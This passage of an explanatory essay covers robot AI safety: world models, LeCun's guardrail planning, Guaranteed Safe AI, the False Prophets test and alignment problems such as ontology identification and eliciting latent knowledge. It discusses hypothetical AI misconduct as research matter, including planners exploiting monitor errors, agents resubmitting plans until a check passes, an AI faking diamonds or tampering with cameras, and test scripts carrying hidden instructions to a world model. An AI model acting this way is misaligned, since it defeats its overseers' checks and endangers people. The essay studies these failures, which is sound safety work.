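The robots are also slow. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the robots have to stop to work out their next movements. They learn much less efficiently than people, who can often change what they do after a single mistake.

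The company announced a successor in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). It tested the new model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. According to company figures reported in Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Relative gains are hard to interpret without the original rates, because a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 48% to 96%.

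Humanoid robots from Apptronik worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, taking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them on trays in the order each car needed. Google DeepMind reports a 96% success rate for this pilot. If that figure is per bracket and the errors are independent, a robot would fill a ten-bracket tray without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. If it is per tray, the robot is much more reliable.

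UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. It also reports Parada's view that developers must choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. The 96% comes from one repetitive job after several weeks of additional training, so it is a poor guide to how well the same robot would handle a kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen.

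Commands also arrive with a delay, because Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. The delay may not matter when a robot is handling brackets, but a robot that needs to catch a falling kettle has a fraction of a second to react. Google DeepMind has a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot itself. Parada says developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

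### Predicting what happens next

A VLA model that has only learned to copy people may choose a good movement without producing any prediction that an engineer could examine. World models are supposed to supply the prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define them by what they do, which happens in two steps. An encoder *e* first turns the history *h* of everything the system has observed and done into an internal state *z*:

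*z*ₜ = *e*(*h*ₜ)

The model then gives the probabilities of different next states if the system takes an action *a*:

*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The full definition allows the model to predict other things too, such as the next camera image, a reward or a safety cost.

The history matters because the current image leaves things out. If a child walks behind a kitchen counter, the child disappears from the picture, and only a model that keeps information from earlier images can predict where the child will come out. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path, and the robot may be too close to stop by the time the error becomes obvious.

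The encoder has to discard some information, and what it can safely discard depends on the purpose. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for bringing kettles to the table. If it can deliver full and empty kettles equally well, the encoder can give both the same internal state, even though only a full kettle can scald somebody. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a state can be good enough for a task without being good enough for safety.

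A planner can use a world model to compare possible actions before taking one, and several proposals for safer AI rely on this. A system can also train inside the model. Dreamer learned behaviour from sequences of events predicted by its world model, and DayDreamer applied learned world models to physical robots. A robot trained this way may no longer use the world model once deployed, but it can keep behaviours it learned from the model's errors. Developers can also use a world model as a simulator for testing other systems.

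World models differ in what they predict, and so in what they are likely to miss. The table groups them into the five overlapping families that Wang and colleagues describe, with kitchen examples.

| Kind of world model | What it predicts | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, such as Dreamer | A compact internal state | The kettle's heat, if the encoder discards it |
| Task-oriented, such as the game-playing system MuZero | Rewards and other quantities needed to choose actions | A danger that does not affect the reward |
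| Generative, such as Genie | Images or video | The true path of spilled water, even if the video looks convincing |
| Object-based or spatial, such as OccWorld | The positions and shapes of things | A child hidden behind a counter |
| Hybrid | The future together with an action or a score | An error that affects both the action and the check on it |

### Pixels or representations

The main technical dispute is whether a world model should produce pictures. Generative models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 do. The original Genie learned from unlabelled video to generate environments that respond to a user's actions. One advantage of such models is that people can watch their predictions and spot physical errors, such as a kettle passing through a table.

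Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that predicting pixels is the wrong objective. Steam from a kettle curls in ways that no model can predict in detail, and the details rarely matter. A generative model has to draw them anyway. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in the space of internal representations. In a version that includes actions, an encoder *E* represents the current scene *x*ₜ, a predictor *P* estimates the representation of the next scene, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the encoder's representation of what actually happened:

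‖*P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖

A JEPA model's encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every scene the same representation, but the predictions would then contain no information. JEPA models therefore need additional measures to keep the representations of different scenes distinct.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers then adapted it to control a robot arm using 62 hours of robot data. They gave the system a picture of the goal, and it searched for movements whose predicted result had a representation close to the picture's. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when the arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new surroundings. This is impressive for so little robot data, but these tasks are much easier than housework such as cleaning a kitchen.

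*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* falls between the two camps. It agrees with LeCun that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but argues that reconstructing a scene is a good way to find out what the internal representation has lost. I think this is the strongest safety argument for keeping some ability to generate pictures.

If a picture reconstructed from the robot's internal state shows an empty floor where a child is standing, engineers have found a serious fault. A picture that includes the child is weaker evidence that the robot is working properly, because the part that draws the picture may fill in details that the robot's planner never uses.

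Investors have backed both approaches. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. So did World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build models of three-dimensional spaces.

### Convincing videos with the wrong physics

Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can conceal physical errors. The 2025 benchmark Physics-IQ tested this with films of real experiments involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. A video model received the beginning of each film and had to generate the rest. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated videos match the real films as closely as the two real films match each other.

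The best of the original models scored below 30. The researchers found no reliable relationship between how realistic a model's videos looked and how accurate their physics was. OpenAI's Sora made the videos hardest to distinguish from real ones, but it had one of the lowest physics scores. The comparison covered only a handful of models, so it cannot rule out a modest relationship. Later in 2025, the Chinese company Sand AI reported a score of 56 for its model Magi-1, which had several frames of each film to work from. Video models are therefore improving at physics, but a convincing video is little evidence that a robot could rely on its physics.

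Small errors also add up. If a model misplaces a kettle by 1 mm in the same direction at every step, its prediction will be wrong by 10 cm after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues explain that planning can make matters worse, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. Among a thousand ways to carry a kettle around a corner, the fastest route predicted to be safe may be one where the model has underestimated how much the water will slosh.

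### From simulation to reality

Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything, and it is much cheaper than paying people to operate robots. But a system can behave differently in the physical world than in simulation, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot that practises carrying simulated water that hardly sloshes may learn to turn corners too fast.

Developers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by basing simulations on real places and combining them with real data. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of a real scene. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the company combined these trials with human demonstrations and 5,000 hours of manipulation data that includes touch. Touch data could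 help robots judge things that cameras capture poorly, such as how firmly to grip a wet handle.

Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models lost very little performance when they moved to the Mercedes-Benz factories. He has an interest in saying so, but the 96% success rate suggests that the drop can be small for a well-defined job. A factory can keep its bins, trays and lighting much the same from day to day. Homes are less orderly, and residents are unlikely to let a company record every room before the robot starts work.

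The type of simulator also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can state the conditions under which a simulator built from physical equations is valid, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. For example, an engineer can check whether the equations cover boiling water, but with a learned simulator they have to find out whether the training videos included enough boiling water and whether the model learned from them correctly.

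The most dangerous events are the hardest to learn from data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Developers can stage some of these events with dummies and cold water, or add them to a simulation by hand, but only if someone has anticipated them.

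## Would an AI that can predict consequences be safer?

A robot with no harmful goal can still scald somebody if it carries a full kettle around a corner without predicting that the water will slosh over the rim. Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA, said in an April 2026 lecture that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

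### The case for prediction

A system that cannot foresee an injury can avoid it only by habit, for example by copying movements that were safe during training. Habits work well in familiar kitchens but help little on a wet floor if none of the demonstrations included one. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. People know enough everyday physics to expect a skid and slow down the first time. Trials in the real world are expensive and dangerous, so LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by observation. A robot could then learn how water moves from video, without spilling it on people.

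Prediction also lets engineers add a safety check before the robot moves. If the robot predicts that the kettle will pass 10 cm from a child's head, its software can reject the plan and record why.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, adds an argument that language models will stay unreliable without a major redesign. They produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

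(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. But coding agents can run their programs and fix what fails. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which sets out the plan of a British research programme, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. At ten tokens a line and one error per 10,000 tokens, the formula gives such a project about one chance in nine million of success.

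The rest of his case survives, and it is stronger for robots, which can't always undo a mistake and try again.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun proposes an alternative he calls objective-driven AI. The system has a world model, a goal, and a way to search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Its safety rules, called guardrail objectives, are penalties or constraints added to the goal so that the system rejects plans that it predicts will cause harm.

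Suppose the robot is considering a plan of *n* actions, *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁. It encodes what its sensors record now, *x*₀, as a starting state, and the world model *P* predicts each later state from the one before:

*s*₀ = *E*(*x*₀)  and  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The planner then looks for the actions that make this total as small as possible:

*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

*T* is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, so it is low if the kettle ends up on the table. *G* is the guardrail cost. The planner adds it up over every predicted state, because a plan can reach the goal and still pass through a dangerous state on the way. Every state used to compute the total, except the starting state, is a prediction.

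A robot can still choose an unsafe plan if its guardrail only adds a penalty to the plan's score. Suppose a robot carrying a kettle scores each plan by adding the seconds it takes to its guardrail penalty, then picks the lowest total. A short route past a child takes 8 seconds and has a penalty of 3, while a longer route takes 12 seconds and has no penalty. The totals are 11 and 12, so the robot walks past the child. If the penalty were 100, it would take the longer route. The developers could instead set a hard limit on the penalty and reject any plan that exceeds it, however fast. The robot would then need a safe fallback for when every plan is rejected, such as putting the kettle down.

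Control engineers have used the same basic method, model-predictive control, since the 1950s. The robot plans a series of actions, carries out only the first one or two, then looks again and replans. This keeps prediction errors from building up over a long plan, though it can't undo a bad first action.

To handle uncertainty, the world model in LeCun's slides can also predict several outcomes of one action, and the planner can prepare for the average or the worst of them. Suppose the water usually rises 1 cm on a corner but occasionally rises 6 cm, and the rim is 4 cm above the surface. A planner that uses the average will keep its speed, while one that uses the worst case will slow down. Neither is protected against outcomes the model doesn't predict.

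For long tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning, each with its own guardrails. The level that moves the robot's arm would then have a guardrail against spilling hot water even if the owner's warning never reached that level, as can happen in π0.5.

The 2022 paper makes the system's built-in costs immutable, so learning cannot erode them. It also lets another module, the configurator, adjust them to suit the task. LeCun suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools, but a cooking robot has to hold a knife, so some adjustment seems necessary. If training shapes the configurator, though, the system might learn to lower a safety cost that interferes with its tasks. Engineers would need to know which costs the configurator can change, and by how much.

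### Proofs and probabilities

LeCun's planner relies on its world model's prediction that a plan is harmless. Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out in 2024, requires a proof. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in the world model. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits how much the system may increase the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

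A simple proof about braking shows how this could work. A robot is moving at speed *v* towards a child at distance *d*, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate *b*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. Engineers can track the difference:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

While the robot brakes, the distance to the child and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. If the robot always starts braking before *h* reaches zero, it will stop in time. Engineers call a function like *h* a barrier function. Finding one for a complicated robot can be very hard, but checking one is often much easier. Under Ammann's programme, AI systems would therefore search for these functions, and a small, trusted program would check the results.

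The proof assumes that the child stands still and that the floor is dry. At 0.5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot stops in 12.5 cm. If a wet floor halves the braking, it needs 25 cm. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to the wet floor. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants monitors that detect when observations no longer fit the model.

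The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, to put such ideas into practice. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees in settings that mix software with physical processes, such as energy grids and supply chains. It hoped the results would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

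The programme has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025), its then director said he had expected to select no teams for the main machine-learning phase, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the teams were meant to develop. The programme moved the £18 million for that phase into mathematical tools. It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. Existing projects will run to completion, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann, who has taken over as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

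This may be a sensible use of the money, but it leaves the hardest part of the original idea largely untested. Engineers can often specify exactly what software should do, so verifying a program would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a usable specification for a physical setting, such as a kitchen with a toddler in it.

Bengio's other proposal, Scientist AI, removes the goal from the system that makes the predictions. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes it as an AI that does not act on the world. It forms theories from evidence and weighs several by how probable they are given that evidence, instead of committing to one. It also answers questions about the theories, including what would happen if another AI carried out a plan, so it can serve as a guardrail for an agent.

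Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a kettle is empty and 10% likely that it is full of boiling water. A quick movement has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone if the kettle is empty and a 30% chance if it is full. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the movement. A system that used only its most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

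Worden argues that such a guardrail must also model people and society, because AI does much of its harm there. A robot could use a physics model to work out how to open the front door safely, but not to decide whether to let in a man who says he has come to read the meter. Worden also argues that the guardrail can't itself be a neural network, because nobody can prove general properties of one. This goes too far, since Ammann lists several kinds of mathematical certificate for systems that contain neural networks, although these certificates may not work at the scale of a household robot.

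### How search finds the model's mistakes

All these designs use a model to judge plans, and a model that judges most plans correctly can still be a poor guard. Suppose a planner considers 100 hazardous ways to bring the kettle, and the world model wrongly passes each one with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. It catches all of them with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, which is about 13%. At least one therefore passes with probability

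1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Hazardous plans are often the fastest, because being careful takes time. Suppose a planner considers 100 dangerous plans, all faster than the safe ones, and picks the fastest plan that its model does not recognise as dangerous. If the model recognises each dangerous plan with 98% probability, independently of the others, the robot will carry out a dangerous plan 87% of the time. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue against language models, with tokens in place of plans.

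Real errors are not independent. If the world model no longer includes a child who is behind the counter, it may wrongly approve every route past the counter. In the extreme case where all 100 plans pass or fail together, the chance that any passes is only 2%, but the robot may make the same mistake every time it encounters that situation.

The problem can arise even if the model is not too optimistic on average. If 100 plans each carry a 3% risk of a burn, and the model's estimates follow a bell curve centred on 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.5%. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate the risk almost every time. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

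Some planners adjust a plan in small steps rather than choosing one from a list. Each step goes in whatever direction improves the predicted outcome, even when the prediction improves only because the model is wrong. After enough steps, the planner can arrive at a movement that no demonstrator would have made and whose outcome the model can't reliably predict.

An uncertainty penalty makes such plans less attractive. Wang and colleagues list among the defences a method called MOPO, which reduces a plan's predicted reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. In terms of costs, the planner minimises

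predicted cost + *λu*

where *u* measures uncertainty and *λ* sets how much it counts. One way to estimate *u* is to train several models separately and see how far their predictions differ. If the quick route has a predicted cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and the slow route has a cost of 12 and an uncertainty of 0.1, then with *λ* at 20 the totals are 18 and 14. The robot takes the slow route. If *λ* is too high, the robot will refuse anything unfamiliar, including things that are safe.

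A penalty on uncertain predictions fails when the model is confident but wrong. Several models trained on the same videos may all leave out the same hazard, and so agree. The planner will then favour plans that rely on this error, because they carry no penalty. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. They warn that people may trust such a check too much.

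The table shows how some design changes would affect the first example, assuming that errors are independent and hazardous plans are always the cheapest.

| Design | Chance that the robot carries out a hazardous plan |
|---|---|
| World model alone, 100 hazardous plans | 87% |
| A penalty that catches nine in ten of the model's errors | 18% |
| The same penalty, but 1,000 hazardous plans | 86% |
| A second, independent model, with the planner free to try again after a rejection | 4% |
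| A second, independent model, with the robot stopping after a rejection | 2% |

A wider search can therefore cancel the benefit of a better check. The last two rows are also relevant to Scientist AI. A predictor with no goals of its own doesn't search for plans that will fool it, but an agent that keeps submitting plans until one passes is in effect doing that search. The robot would be safer if it stopped and asked a person after the first rejection.

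Some safeguards don't depend on predictions. For example, a motor controller can limit a robot arm's speed whenever a sensor detects a hot load, whatever the world model predicts. Such limits can prevent only simple kinds of harm, but a planner can't get around them by exploiting a mistake in the world model.

### A test on computer commands

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often world models go wrong when someone tries to mislead them. The models it tested were text-based and predicted what a computer, rather than a robot, would do when an agent ran a command. An agent could use such a model to check a command before running it. In one example, a clean-up script deletes files from a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model predicts the result as if the setting exists, but it doesn't exist on the real machine, so the script deletes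 system files instead.

They used a freely available language model to write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They ran every script in an isolated test environment with a limit of 30 seconds, then asked two world models to predict the exact output and the exit code, a number that reports whether a program succeeded. The models were Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). This is how often each prediction was exactly right:

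| What made the script difficult | Qwen, exit code | Qwen, output | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 100% | 96% | 55% |
| Long computations | 72% | 48% | 31% |
| Randomness or timing | 94% | 31% | 9% |
| Details of particular software versions | 95% | 41% | 9% |
| Networks, devices or the current time | 87% | 5% | 11% |
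| Very long outputs | 87% | 25% | 16% |

The paper's headline failure rate of up to 95% corresponds to Qwen's worst result. When scripts depended on things outside them, Qwen predicted their output correctly 5% of the time. This measure is harsh because a world model fails if it gets the time wrong by a second, though the mistake may be harmless. On the same scripts, Qwen predicted the exit code correctly 87% of the time. Imgrund and colleagues measured wrong predictions, not harmful actions by an agent, and they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model.

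The errors are more worrying than the headline result because both models were least accurate when something was about to go wrong, which is when a safety check most needs to be accurate. They tended to predict that scripts would work. Qwen gave the right exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. CWM got 1% of those 75 right. When the researchers repeated the test with a one-hour limit, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

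Some of these errors will probably become less common as models improve. Qwen already ignored most of the hidden instructions. Better models can't eliminate others, because no program can predict the running time of every other program, and a script alone doesn't show whether a distant server will be available in ten seconds.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model more information about the machine and training it on attacks. The agent can also get values such as the date or a random number in advance, but it must then use the same values when it runs the real command. For events that can't be fixed in advance, the agent can run the world model several times and check whether the predictions differ. Limits on time, memory and output would contain some of the remaining damage. In general, they advise treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted.

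Much of this carries over to robots. A robot can't deduce from its instructions whether there is a child behind a closed door, so it should look. The computer agent's rule of acting on the same values it checked is harder to follow in a house, because the child may move between the check and the action. If nobody trusts the world model's prediction about a script, a computer agent can run the script in an isolated copy of the machine, but a robot can't test an action in an exact copy of the kitchen and the family in it.

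### What the costs should measure

Better predictions would not help if the planner's costs measured the wrong thing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this objection to LeCun's design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He points out that LeCun's paper offers only brief suggestions for the built-in costs that are supposed to make the system kind, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, and does not explain how to compute them.

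To fill the gap, Byrnes suggests that developers could ask people to label video from a robot's cameras, marking whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. They could then train a network to predict the labels, freeze it and use its score as the robot's objective. But a machine that maximised this score might keep people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, since they would be close by, free of pain and full of praise. It might also find that certain textures in a video produce very high scores and spend its time watching them. Freezing the network prevents further learning from changing it, but doesn't stop the planner from finding inputs that fool it.

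The critic, the part of LeCun's system that learns to estimate future costs, has the same problem as the world model. It learns from past experience, and a capable planner will consider plans unlike anything in that experience. Byrnes expects the planner to seek out plans that the critic wrongly rates as good. These are errors in what the system values, so perfect predictions of physical events would not remove them.

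Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. The cost functions in LeCun's design take the system's representation of the world as their input, so a video of happy people might not fool them as easily as it would a network that sees only camera images. This makes the weakness harder to exploit but doesn't remove it, because the representation is also learned and can be wrong. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a published reply by another writer, accepts that LeCun's architecture needs changes and suggests some that might address the objections.

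LeCun's general answer to such worries is that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe much as they made aircraft safe, through testing and redundancy. Engineers would still need to know what to put in the cost function. His 2024 slides define guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", a definition that gives the terms' purpose but not a way to compute them.

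How much this matters depends on the machine. Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that could do scientific research as well as people, whose cost function would have to cover an enormous range of possible plans. A robot that carries kettles needs a much simpler one. Its developers could require it to keep any liquid above 50 °C at least a metre from people who have not asked for it, and could test that rule thoroughly. But even this rule works only if the robot's world model contains something that corresponds to a person.

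## Would a grounded AI divide up the world as we do?

Suppose a family tells its robot, "Keep the child safe." The robot's world model consists of 10,000 unlabeled numbers that change as the robot sees, hears and touches things, and the model predicts the next camera image very well. To turn the request into a guardrail objective, the developers need a rule that takes these numbers as input and outputs a high penalty whenever the child is in danger.

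There may be no simple rule for matching the robot's variables to our categories. Training favoured whatever variables helped to predict images. One might track small, warm things that move unpredictably, which would include the cat but leave out a child asleep under a blanket. Information about the child might be spread across hundreds of variables that also describe the furniture. In Smith's terms, the robot registers the kitchen differently from the family, but it can still predict images very well. In a small real example, Othello-GPT recorded whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, so an engineer who mistook that variable for "black" would have been wrong on every second move.

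### The diamond maximiser

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside a system's own model of the world, the things that human values refer to. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains it using a much simpler goal than a child's safety. An AI with unlimited computing power has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

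Even this goal is hard to write down. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, so they may not know what a carbon atom really is. If they do know, they may still be unable to find carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world.

Arbital first considers a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches all programs up to some limit on length and running time for ones that predict its sensor readings. A program that predicts the images from the agent's webcam might contain a detailed simulation of the world, but the programmers have no general method for finding the diamonds in it. They understand only the images it predicts. If they tell the AI to maximise pictures of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a robot with the goal of seeing a happy child could meet that goal by looking at a photograph of one.

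The programmers could instead choose the model's vocabulary in advance. In Arbital's next version, the AI considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them before they knew about the nucleus. Each atom has a type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then count the right kind of type-6 atoms in any future the AI considers.

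The count works, but the physics is wrong because none of the AI's hypotheses allow atoms to have parts. When the AI sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer and give no value to real ones. Arbital leaves open how such an AI would behave.

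A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Rebinding can also involve value judgements. Carbon-14 is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human brains. The family's robot could face a similar question about a 13-year-old who wants to make tea. A better model of 13-year-olds would not be enough for it to decide whether to keep this one away from the kettle.

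Household robots are unlikely to discover new physics, but according to Arbital, the problem will probably appear much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. If a software update replaced the robot's world model, the variable that tracked the child might disappear or begin to track something else.

A commenter under the article objects that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which tempts people to define diamonds by hand in a fixed vocabulary. If an AI learned what "programmer" means from experience, it could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply for modern robots, which learn the word "child" from enormous numbers of sentences and pictures. But it doesn't show that a robot's goal will follow the word's meaning, and the commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the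 world is a real problem.

### Moving a goal to a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a method for rebinding. He wrote that an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined, because the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its surroundings, and the agent may manipulate the readings.

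His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The goal is a utility function *U* that scores every state of the old model.

To score the states of the new model, the agent needs a function *φ* that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. A new state's score is then the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc also uses a function from old states to new ones, which he writes as *φ*⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse.

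A good pair of functions lets each model stand in for the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent looks for the functions that minimise

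Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words rather than his printed formula, which has an extra factor in each term, apparently by mistake.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result, shown in the first three columns below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, keeping off old square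 3 because a child is sleeping there.

| New square | Matching old square | Score for standing at the right end | Penalty for disturbing the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still aims to stand at the right end, so the original goal is preserved. The other goal is preserved less well. If the child is on the middle square of the five, the agent applies only half the penalty there and the full penalty on square 4, which is empty. This happens because the calculation matches the shapes of the two corridors and uses no information about where the child is.

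The right end is easy to translate because the agent can sense when it is there. The translation is much less reliable in the middle. An agent that moves right from new square 2 will arrive at square 3, but if it predicts the move using the old model, it gives square 3 a probability of only 28% and square 4 72%. So in this example the method works best for a goal that the agent can check directly with its sensors, although de Blanc wanted goals that go beyond what the sensors can detect.

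De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he left open what to do when they change. This gap is important for robots because a manufacturer might add a thermal camera or touch sensors at the same time as a new world model.

### Values that depend on a person's model

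People's own concepts cause a further difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things people infer rather than sense directly. A parent sees light and hears sound but cares about a child, and wants the child to be safe even when the parent isn't watching and will never find out.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They might miss a genocide in one of the worlds and object only when the pictures include a news report about mass graves. The AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them, but people would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their picture of the world. Wentworth's example is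 a premodern person evaluating genetic engineering.

An AI can therefore use the person's model and make wrong predictions wherever that model is wrong, or use a better model that may not include the things the person values. Wentworth asks, for example, what an AI should do for somebody who wants ghosts to be happy.

Some cases are easier. Parents in the early nineteenth century wanted to protect their children from miasma, the bad air that many people blamed for disease. A robot with a modern model of biology would find no miasma to remove. It could still do what the parents wanted by preventing infections, but only if it worked out that they feared the air because they thought it caused illness.

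Wentworth thinks some concepts don't have this problem. An alien with a very different model of the world could still recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree gives information about others. He asks how to tell which of a person's concepts correspond to something in the world or in an AI's model, and what each corresponds to.

### Asking about what the cameras miss

If engineers can't find the child among the robot's variables, they could train another network to answer questions about those variables. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for people to control, so an AI controls it. A "predictor" uses recent camera images and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The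 AI then searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people.

Some of those actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the images would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the images correctly unless its internal variables reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", which reads those variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

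People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and answers from those. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

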